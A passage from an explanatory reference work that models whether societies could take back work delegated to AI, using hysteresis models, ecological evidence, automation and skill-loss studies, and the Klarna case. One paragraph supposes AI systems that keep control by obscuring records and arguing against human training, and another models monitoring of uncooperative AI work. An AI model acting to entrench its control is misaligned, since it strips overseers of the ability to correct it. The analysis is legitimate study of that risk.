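| *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* | AI skill | No fixed width | The skill a person has left |
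| *The enrichment paradox* | AI capability | No return | Social pressure to keep delegating |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Accuracy of AI advice | No return | General knowledge has fallen too low |
| Battu | Intensity of AI use | No return | Capacity has fallen too low |
| EleutherAI | Accidental production of uncooperative work | None, 30% or no return | Repairs destroy 0%, 70% or 100% of what they catch |

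### Why the percentages are not a ranking

Three of these widths are 30% or 31%, but each is a fall in a very different quantity. One is the pressure to hand decisions over, relative to the ease of taking them back. Another is the number of new users that each AI user brings in. The third is the amount of uncooperative work that developers produce by accident. Nobody knows how hard it would be to bring about any of these falls, so the similar percentages don't mean that they would be equally hard.

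The percentage also depends on how one measures the driver. Suppose AI's score on some test has to drop from 90 to 60, a fall of one-third. If every tenfold cut in training compute lowered the score by 10 points, the same change would require cutting compute by 99.9%.

People could reduce c/r by 31% either by handing decisions over 31% more slowly or by taking them back 45% faster. Different institutions might be responsible for these two changes, and their chances of success might be very different.

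As with the lake, a larger cut is needed if c/r has risen past the takeover value. If c/r had doubled from that value before anyone acted, the cut needed would be 66% instead of 31%.

### Distance, time and loss

The loop width doesn't show how long recovery would take or what people would lose in the meantime, and a society might find either harder to bear than the fall in the driver.

In the small model, a larger cut makes recovery faster. The table uses a 1% reserve and a take-back rate r of 1 per year. With that reserve, AI takes over at a c/r of 0.260.

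| c/r reduced to | Size of the cut | Time for AI's share to fall from 96% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 35% | About 100 years |
| 0.10 | 62% | 24 years |
| 0 | 100% | 12 years |

The first cut goes only slightly beyond the return threshold of 0.179, and change is slow near a fold. A government that made exactly the cut calculated from the model might see almost no improvement for decades and conclude that the policy had failed.

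People could also change the state directly, as the ecologists did when they removed fish from murky lakes. At c/r = 0.20, AI's share is stable at either 27% or 93%, and the boundary between them is at 80%. A temporary programme that brought the share from 93% to just below 80% would be enough, because the share would then fall to 27% on its own. With this approach, the driver would need to fall by only 23%. Battu recommends something similar, using apprenticeships, protected practice and retraining to lift capacity above the threshold.

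Waiting longer to stop using AI can make recovery much slower. Suppose AI use in Battu's example jumps to its maximum when capacity is at 50%, its level at the fold. Capacity then drops to 10% after 2.8 time units and to 5% after 3.8. One unit is the time completely unused capacity would take to shrink by 63%. If people then stop using AI altogether, capacity takes 4.4 units to get back to 50% from 10%, but 18.5 units from 5%, so waiting one more unit adds about 14 units to the recovery. Below 4.6%, capacity keeps shrinking even without AI.

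The loop also appears wider when the driver changes faster. In a simulation, Lambiotte raised the benefit of AI from 0.1 to 1.2 and then lowered it. When the rise was very slow, most people were using AI by the time the benefit reached 0.86, and most had stopped by the time it fell to 0.45. When the rise was more than 30 times faster, the values were 1.11 and 0.19. The apparent loop width was 48% in the slow run and 83% in the fast one, although the underlying folds were the same. If people reconsider their use of AI once a week, the fast rise takes about two years, so a society that measured its own loop during rapid change could badly overestimate its width.

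The losses during a return to human control depend on which driver people lower. In Lambiotte's model, the benefit of AI is also what its users earn, so lowering it to 0.32 means nearly everyone produces about a third of what an expert could until enough of them relearn the work. A law that limits delegation would leave AI as good as before, but people would have to work without its help and would make more mistakes while they practised.

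Restoring human control could also mean slower technical progress. EleutherAI used its model to examine the fairly successful recovery in *AI 2027*, setting leakage at 0.9, more than ten times its central estimate. To keep the uncooperative share just above 10%, monitoring and repair would both have to be about 30 times as effective. EleutherAI estimates that developers in the scenario slow AI progress to a tenth of its pace and do ten times as much safety work. If the benefits of safety research grow with the square root of effort, this gives an improvement of 10 × √10, or about 32 times. EleutherAI warns that the result would be very different if leakage were 0.8 or 0.99.

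### What makes a loop wide

In the models, how far conditions would have to be reversed depends mostly on what people have left to rebuild from after the takeover. In the small model, this is their reserve of capacity to take back control. In the AI labour model, it is the uncooperative work that repairs redirect rather than destroy.

In Lambiotte's model, people who occasionally try the other way of working at random play a role similar to the reserve. If they do so 0.5% of the times they reconsider, the loop width falls from 68% to 56%, and at 2% it falls to 41%. Unlike the reserve, this experimentation also makes the takeover happen earlier, because it puts AI users among the experts for others to copy. The takeover threshold falls from 1 to 0.91 at the 0.5% rate and to 0.82 at 2%.

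The loop's width also depends on how steeply take-back capacity falls as AI's share rises. With a 1% reserve, the loop is 8% wide if capacity falls in proportion to the human share raised to the power 1.5, 31% wide if the exponent is 2, and 53% wide if it is 3. Someone who knew the reserve exactly but not the exponent could therefore misjudge the width by more than a factor of six.

How fast people relearn skills matters more than how fast they forget them. In Lambiotte's model without random experimentation, the rate at which skills fade affects neither threshold. Doubling the relearning rate raises the return point from 0.32 to 0.49, which narrows the loop from 68% to 51%. Slower forgetting does delay lock-in. With the default values, a temporary rise in AI's benefit has to last about 16 time units to lock the population in, but if skills fade at a quarter of the default speed, it has to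 last about 37. AI tools that keep their users thinking might therefore delay a lasting change, while training for people who return to unaided work would make it easier to undo.

AI systems might also act to keep control once they had it, for example by making records harder for people to follow or by arguing against spending money on human training. None of these widths fully allows for that. In the small model with a 1% reserve, the handover rate c has to fall by 31% from its takeover value to restore human control. If AI systems made it twice as hard to take decisions back after the takeover, c would have to fall by 66%. If the reserve also shrank to 0.1%, c would have to fall by 88%. Rival AI systems might help people instead, but a width calculated with fixed parameters is probably too small if the systems in control are trying to keep it.

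### Do people switch back at the point where they switched over?

Psychologists have studied a small version of this question since the early 1990s in people who supervise automatic equipment. In an experiment published in 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, where they could set each of two pumps and a heater to manual or automatic control. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that participants completed 10 training and 50 experimental trials over three days, with pump faults on trials 26 and 40. Lee and Moray concluded that people choose between the two modes by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in their own ability. The 2021 paper also cites their work, including a 1994 follow-up, as evidence that people lose trust quickly and build it slowly.

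*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) turned these ideas into a mathematical model. An operator's preference for automation gradually approaches the difference between the automation's capability and the operator's own. The operator switches to automatic control when this preference rises above a threshold, and to manual control when it falls below the negative of that threshold. In between, they stay in their current mode.

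A threshold for switching between manual control and automation produces hysteresis even if nobody loses any skill. Suppose an operator's own capability is 0.7 and they switch only when the automation's capability differs from theirs by 0.1. If the automation's capability changes slowly and the operator judges it accurately, they adopt it at 0.8 and give it up at 0.6. The loop width is 25%, meaning that the automation's capability must fall 25% below the adoption point before the operator takes back control.

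How far conditions must be reversed also depends on what the operator can observe. Air traffic controllers can see how well their radar is working even when they ignore its information, but people can judge a photocopier's automatic sorter only by using it. In Gao and Lee's model, when people can't observe a capability, their belief about it drifts back to what they first thought. The same rule can apply to their belief about their own ability. Someone who has relied on automation for years might believe they are still as good as when they started, and take over in an emergency they can no longer handle. Others might underestimate themselves and leave the automation on too long.

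The model predicts that people return to manual control at a different level of reliability from the one at which they left it. The 1992 experiment fits the model's assumption that trust takes time to change, but it doesn't show where the two switching points are, because the faults came on fixed trials. To find them, researchers would have to raise and lower reliability gradually and record when each person switched. The finding that people lose trust quickly is mildly encouraging for human control, since a visible failure could prompt them to take over before the automation's average performance had fallen far.

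A three-day experiment also leaves little time for skills to fade. *The enrichment paradox* cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. After 12 weeks of AI assistance, they found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, at a 21% lower rate when they worked without it. The paper estimates a forgetting rate of 2% a week from this study, but only 0.2% a month for airline pilots, about 40 times slower. Each estimate rests on a single measurement, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some professions might have decades to change their minds and others only months.

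### A company that took work back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, took back some of the work it had delegated to AI. Fortune (2024) reported in February that Klarna's chatbot was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. The average conversation had dropped from 11 minutes to 2, and the company expected the chatbot to add $40 million to its profit that year. Finextra reported that Klarna had also cut its workforce from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year by not replacing people who left. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to reach 2,000.

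In May 2025, a little over 14 months after the chatbot report, Siemiatkowski announced a recruitment drive so that customers could always speak to a person. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* attributes the change to poor-quality support and dissatisfied customers. The company had lowered its opinion of the service, although AI hadn't become more expensive or less capable in the meantime. In the models, this corresponds to a fall in AI's perceived skill.

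Klarna still had skilled people available. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that the company was still using a few thousand human agents employed by outside firms. It was testing a more flexible arrangement, in which people could log in and work remotely, and hoped this would eventually replace those agents. Klarna looked for recruits among students, people in rural areas and its keen customers, so it presumably didn't expect training them to take years.

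The reversal was also partial. ITPro reports that Siemiatkowski did not expect to rehire many human workers. Klarna had kept a substantial reserve throughout and had delegated only two-thirds of its chats to AI. In terms of the small model, the company may never have left the basin of the human-controlled state.

OpenAI's shutdown of its training service in July 2026 was another kind of reversal, but it was temporary and didn't permanently return the agents' work to people. These two cases show that organisations can change course after a visible failure, but neither organisation had to rebuild a skill its staff had lost.

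Reported reversals are also likely to be the easy ones. Fortune (2025) cites an IBM survey in which only a quarter of companies' AI projects delivered the promised return. When a project disappoints early, the people who used to do the work may still be there or be easy to find. If AI does the work well for ten years, the company has less reason to reverse the decision and may have nobody left who could take over. Such a company has little to announce, so it would rarely appear in collections of reported reversals.

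### When there is nobody left to hire

Klarna could recruit people because other companies still employed customer service staff and most adults can learn the job fairly quickly. In a model of Klarna alone, these people are an outside reserve, like the migrants who keep a species from disappearing locally. A society that had delegated the same work everywhere would have no such reserve. Its former workers might still remember some of the job, but every organisation that wanted to take work back from AI would be competing for them at once.

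Teaching capacity could then limit how quickly human control returns. Suppose 1% of the people a profession needs can still work without AI, and each can train one more person every three years. If the newly trained people also teach, the number of trained people doubles every three years and reaches half of what the profession needs after about 17 years. One hospital could avoid this wait by hiring from other hospitals, but that would not increase the total number of trained people.

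A return to unaided work also depends on who still has the skills. Lambiotte simulated populations in which 70% of people used AI and the average skill was 0.6, with each person either fully skilled or completely unskilled. The results imply that the population returns to unaided work if all the non-users and 43% of the AI users are skilled. With the same average skill, everyone ends up using AI if 30% of the non-users and 73% of the AI users are skilled. In this example, a non-user's skill counts about three times as much toward a return to unaided work as the same skill in an AI user. This is because others can see the non-user succeeding without AI, while the AI user's skill is fading.

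A government that kept a register of retired experts might therefore have a smaller reserve than it thought. The same number of people working every day without AI would keep their skills, train others and show that the work could still be done without it. They would also cost more each year for as long as AI did the work better, so a government under pressure to save money might cut them long before it needed them.

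## Is there evidence that two such regimes exist?

No experiment or historical record has yet shown that human control and AI control are alternative stable states. The loop widths in the previous section come from models that assume feedbacks strong enough to produce them. Trials with students and doctors suggest that people get worse at work they hand to AI. This loss of skill is one part of those feedbacks, but a model with a smooth transition between human and AI control also predicts it. Ecologists have spent decades testing for alternative stable states in systems they can measure and manipulate, and have often failed to find them.

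### What would count as evidence

Suppose researchers could study many similar offices with the same AI systems, budgets and rules. Alternative stable states would show up in three ways. Offices that started out delegating different shares of their decisions to AI would continue to delegate different shares. An office that handed most decisions to AI during an emergency would not take them back when the emergency ended. And if the pressure to delegate rose slowly and then fell slowly, offices would hand decisions over at one level of pressure and take them back at a lower one.

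It takes time to show that a state is stable. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, count a state as stable only if it lasts until every individual in the system has been replaced. For an office, the nearest equivalent might be the time it takes for the whole staff to turn over.

A sudden change is much weaker evidence. If a cheap new AI agent came out in March and AI's share of decisions had doubled by June, the driver would have jumped, and the share could have followed it without any fold. The records from before and after would also form two separate clusters. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) lists five signs of a true fold: an abrupt shift, a positive feedback behind it, a gradual change in the driver, two or more clusters of values, and hysteresis.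 A steep but smooth response can show the first four.

In the small model of delegation, two clusters can arise without a fold. With a reserve of 5%, each value of c/r has only one balance point. If many offices had values of c/r spread evenly between about 0.17 and 0.41, about 42% would settle with AI making 20–40% of decisions, 38% with AI making 65–85%, and only 20% in between (calculated for this reference). Someone who surveyed these offices once would see two groups and might conclude that there were two regimes, even though any office would move smoothly from one group to the other and back as its c/r changed.

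Only data on what happens when the pressure reverses can distinguish the two explanations, and few records include a reversal. *Reduced precipitation can induce ecosystem regime shifts in lakes*, a study of a lake that turned green in dry years, notes that testing properly for hysteresis would require a longer record than its own, in which rainfall both rose and fell. The pressure to delegate to AI has so far moved mostly in one direction.

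### How ecologists' tests turned out

Schröder and colleagues found 35 experiments that could in principle have tested for alternative stable states. Thirteen found them, eight found that they were absent, and the other 14 were unsuitable, mostly because they were too short.

| Test | What the researchers do | Two states found | Two states absent | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Raise the driver slowly, lower it again, and compare the two thresholds | 1 | 0 | 1 |
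| Non-recovery | Disturb the system and see whether it returns | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | Start copies of the system at different points under the same conditions | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | Treat copies identically and see whether they split into groups | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Loop width can be measured directly only with the discontinuity test, and just one experiment, on baker's yeast, had completed it conclusively.

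Ten of the 12 conclusive laboratory experiments found alternative stable states, compared with three of the nine in the field. Schröder and colleagues suggest that laboratory systems may be too artificial, or that constant disturbance in nature may stop systems from settling into either state. Good tests may also be harder to run outdoors. A society is more like the field sites, since nobody can hold its conditions constant.

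Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) later mapped a fold in detail in a laboratory experiment with yeast, reported in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*. They grew the yeast on table sugar, which the cells have to break down outside their walls. Each cell benefits from the sugar its neighbours break down, so sparse populations grow slowly. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh sugar solution. The driver was the dilution factor. At a factor of 750, for example, they kept one part in 750.

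The researchers started yeast populations at many densities and repeated this at eight dilution factors. At a dilution factor of 250, the yeast always survived. Between 500 and 1,600, dense populations settled at a steady level and sparse ones died out, while only some of those that started near the boundary between the two survived. At higher dilution factors, all the populations collapsed. A one-day dose of salt did no lasting harm at low dilution factors but wiped out populations at higher ones.

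The yeast's other stable state is extinction, so changing the dilution can't bring the population back after a complete collapse. If a few cells survived, the dilution factor would have to fall from about 1,600 to between 250 and 500 for the population to recover, a cut of roughly 70–85% (calculated for this reference). Recovery in the small model also depends on having some reserve left.

Near the fold, the populations also recovered more slowly from small disturbances. Fluctuations that had lasted less than two days lasted more than a week. In theory, people could watch for this slowdown and act before a system tipped. In the nine lakes that O'Brien and colleagues studied, however, most warning signals of this kind did no better than chance. Jeff Gore, who led the yeast work, told MIT News that sudden changes happen in the wild, but that it is very hard to prove that a fold causes them.

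Hillebrand et al. (2020) looked for thresholds in 4,601 measurements of how ecosystems respond to pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. The measurements came from 36 meta-analyses, studies that pool the results of many others. In 23 of the 36, the response changed as the pressure grew. Only three showed a pattern consistent with a threshold, and none showed two clusters of responses.

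The same team also ran its tests on simulated data and found that even moderate noise could hide a real threshold. Lade (2021) and three co-authors made the related objection that pooling ecosystems with thresholds at different levels of pressure can blur the thresholds into a gradual trend. They also pointed to the many individual cases in which researchers have documented thresholds. Hillebrand (2021) and the same co-authors accepted that thresholds exist, but replied that these cases are weak evidence of how common they are, because studies that find no threshold are hard to publish.

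Both sides make a valid point that also applies to AI. Data pooled from thousands of firms might show delegation rising smoothly even if each firm had a fold. Newspapers and other accounts would mostly cover firms that changed abruptly rather than those that changed a little each year.

Lakes are the standard teaching example, but even that example is disputed. In 2023 the ecologist Thomas Davidson (not the Davidson who wrote about gradual disempowerment) and colleagues analysed 2,986 summer averages from 902 lakes in Denmark and the United States. They compared single years with averages over three and five years. If lakes stayed clear or murky for long periods at the same nutrient level, averaging should have removed the noise and left two distinct groups, but they found only one. In the five-year averages, nutrient levels explained more than 80% of the variation in chlorophyll, which indicates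 how much algae a lake contains.

In *Major limnology paradigm questioned by new study* (2023), co-author Graeber limits the conclusion to temperate lakes. He also says that only lower nutrient inputs can keep a lake clear in the long term, and that adding predatory fish cannot. This conflicts with the whole-lake experiments described earlier, in which removing fish seemed to produce a lasting clear state. According to Davidson and colleagues, lakes treated this way usually turn murky again within five to ten years unless nutrients also fall.

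Lade's objection about pooling might apply here too, since 902 lakes could have many different thresholds. But Davidson and colleagues first tested their method on simulated lakes, and it detected alternative states when they were present. O'Brien and colleagues examined each lake separately and got more mixed results. They had 18 records, covering plant and animal plankton in nine lakes, and classified four as showing a true fold. In Lake Washington, only the plant plankton met their criteria. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still treats shallow lakes as the classic case.

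Everyone in this dispute agrees that water plants help keep water clear, but they disagree about whether that feedback is strong enough to hold a lake in one state for decades. Similarly, losing practice could make people rely more on AI, but this feedback could still be too weak to create a second regime.

### An earlier attempt to find folds in society

Social scientists were enthusiastic about folds once before. In the 1960s the French mathematician René Thom classified the ways a smooth system can change suddenly, of which the fold is the simplest. His *catastrophe theory* became fashionable in the 1970s, and Christopher Zeeman, its best-known promoter, applied it to prison disturbances and to a stressed dog that switches between cowering and attacking.

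In 1977 Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* for faulty reasoning and exaggerated claims. Sussmann and Zahler (1978), in *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences*, took a model of war by Isnard and Zeeman as their main example. They argued that the folds in such models only restate that behaviour changes suddenly and do not explain why.

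Loosely defined variables make this mistake easy. Aggression, for example, has no natural unit, so a modeller can stretch or squeeze its scale until the observations lie on a folded curve. The encyclopedia article *Catastrophe Theory* adds that social scientists often overlooked the conditions of Thom's classification, which describes a system only near one point and only after a suitable change of variables. The classification therefore cannot determine the width of the loop, which depends on the original scale and on the system's behaviour far from the fold.

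Some later writers thought the reaction against catastrophe theory had gone too far. Casetti (1997), in *Catastrophe models and the expansion method*, blamed much of it on overly simple applications that were not designed for statistical testing, and proposed a way to estimate such models from economic data. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, asked whether economists had discarded the useful parts of the theory along with the bad. Others remained doubtful. *Catastrophe theory and economic modelling at the back of an envelope* gives economists a step-by-step procedure for using the theory, and finds that following it shows how little of economics the theory fits.

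The small model of delegation is open to the same criticism. Its fold depends on an assumed exponent, so it proves nothing about society. Control is also at least as hard to measure as aggression. To avoid repeating the mistakes of the 1970s, researchers would have to define their variables before collecting data and compare the folded model with a smooth one that makes a different prediction.

### What the trials of AI and skill show

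The best human evidence concerns skill. *The enrichment paradox* draws on four studies of people who relied on AI or other automation:

| Study | People and tool | Exposure | Result without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Students using GPT-4 | Four 90-minute sessions | Exam scores 17% lower than those of students without it |
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced endoscopists using AI | 12 weeks | Adenoma detection rate down 21% |
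| Dahmani and Bohbot | Drivers using satellite navigation | Three years | Worse spatial memory in heavier users |
| Casner and Schooler | Airline pilots using autopilot | Much of a career | 38% failed basic tests of situational awareness |

The student trial is the strongest of these because it had a comparison group. Students who used a version of GPT-4 that gave hints instead of answers did no worse in the exam than students without AI, so how people use AI seems to matter as well as whether they use it. The endoscopy result compares detection rates before and after AI arrived, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the drop. The navigation result is a correlation, and people whose memory was already getting worse might have used navigation more. The pilots' hand-flying skills held up well, but their awareness of the aircraft's situation declined.

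All four results are consistent with skill fading through disuse. They don't help to decide between one stable state and two, because both kinds of model predict that skill falls while people delegate. *The enrichment paradox* acknowledges this and instead compares predictions about what happens after AI is taken away. It predicts that skill will stay near zero in people who have lost enough of it, whereas three simpler models predict that skill will return to its old level.

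The paper cites the student trial as preliminary support, saying that students who kept some practice "recovered fully" while those who delegated completely had persistent deficits. But it also reports that the first group, who received hints, had no decline, so they had nothing to recover from. A single round of exams also cannot show that the other group's deficit persisted.

None of the four figures comes from testing people again after months without the tool. The periods of use were also short compared with the time skills take to fade. At the paper's estimated rates, the students' four sessions covered about a fifth of the time in which unused skill would shrink by 63%, the endoscopists' 12 weeks covered about a quarter, and even the pilots' careers covered only about half (calculated for this reference). Schröder and colleagues would probably have put all four studies in the "unsuitable"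 column. The trials were designed to answer a different question.

### An experiment that could tell the difference

A better test is feasible for individual skill. It would need a task that beginners can learn in months and that has known right answers. One example is finding fractures in archived X-rays, where mistakes would harm no patients. A few hundred trainees would be enough to start.

Researchers would randomly give some trainees more initial training than others, so that the groups differed in skill but not in talent. For a short period, they would also set how much each group delegated. After that, everyone would have the same AI and could use it as much as they liked. This free choice is essential because fixing delegation throughout would remove the feedback that produces two stable states in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*.

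The table compares that model's predictions with those of a smooth rival, in which everyone soon settles into delegating 20% of their tasks whatever their skill. It uses the default values from before, including an AI skill of 0.5. (All the predictions in this part of the section are calculations made for this reference.)

| Starting skill | Starting delegation | Skill after 12 time units, with two stable states | Skill after 12 time units, smooth rival |
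|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10% | Above 0.8 | About 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 35% | Below 0.1 | About 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 10% | Above 0.8 | About 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 35% | Above 0.8 | About 0.67 |

If trainees needed about three months of unaided practice to get from a skill of 0.1 to 0.5, one time unit would be about a month and this stage would take a year. The groups would grow apart if there were two stable states and converge if there were one. Trainees who started near the boundary might also split into two clusters, as the yeast did.

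The wrong choice of AI could invalidate the test. With an AI skill of 0.9, all four groups would lose their skill, and the experimenters might wrongly conclude that only one stable state exists. Schröder and colleagues give the same warning about ecological experiments, which can detect two states only under conditions where both exist. The experiment would therefore need AI systems of several strengths, including some much weaker than the best available.

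Withdrawing AI would not by itself show whether two stable states exist. Without AI, anyone with some skill left eventually relearns the task, even in the models with two stable states, including the one in *The enrichment paradox*. The speed of recovery would still provide the first good estimate of how fast people relearn.

The two models predict different results when trainees regain access to AI after a break. Suppose some trainees have fallen to a skill of 0.1 and lose access to AI for periods of different lengths. When access returns, everyone starts by delegating 24% of their tasks and can then choose freely. In the model with two stable states, trainees keep their recovered skill if the break lasted more than about 2.3 time units, and otherwise lose it again. In the smooth model, everyone eventually drifts back to a skill of 0.67, however long the break lasted.

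This step would also rule out a simpler explanation for groups that stay apart, namely that people keep delegating as much as they did in the first few weeks out of habit. Habit alone would not make skill last only after breaks longer than a certain length.

To measure the loop's width, researchers could add a discontinuity test, in which they slowly improve the AI, then slowly make it worse, and record when each trainee switches. The AI would have to change much more slowly than people learn and forget, because a fast change makes the loop look wider than it is. The test could take several years, which may be why ecologists have completed so few tests of this kind.

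### Why nobody can run this on a society

A clear result from the trainees would apply to one skill in one group of people and would not show whether institutions can take back authority. Experiments on institutions are much harder. A government could randomly assign 60 local benefit offices to different starting levels of delegation and follow them for ten years. But an office that lost its skilled staff could hire from the other 59, which would probably make recovery look easier than it is.

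There are no independent copies of a whole society to compare, because countries differ in their laws, wealth and history and use many of the same AI models. A test for two stable regimes would also require AI capability to stay steady for as long as it takes to replace a generation of officials, but capability now changes substantially within a year. Finding the boundary between the regimes would require pushing a society across it, at the risk that it could not return.

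Ecologists face a milder version of this problem. Of the 35 experiments that Schröder and colleagues reviewed, only two manipulated a whole ecosystem, in both cases a shallow lake. One found no alternative stable states, and the other was not a suitable test.
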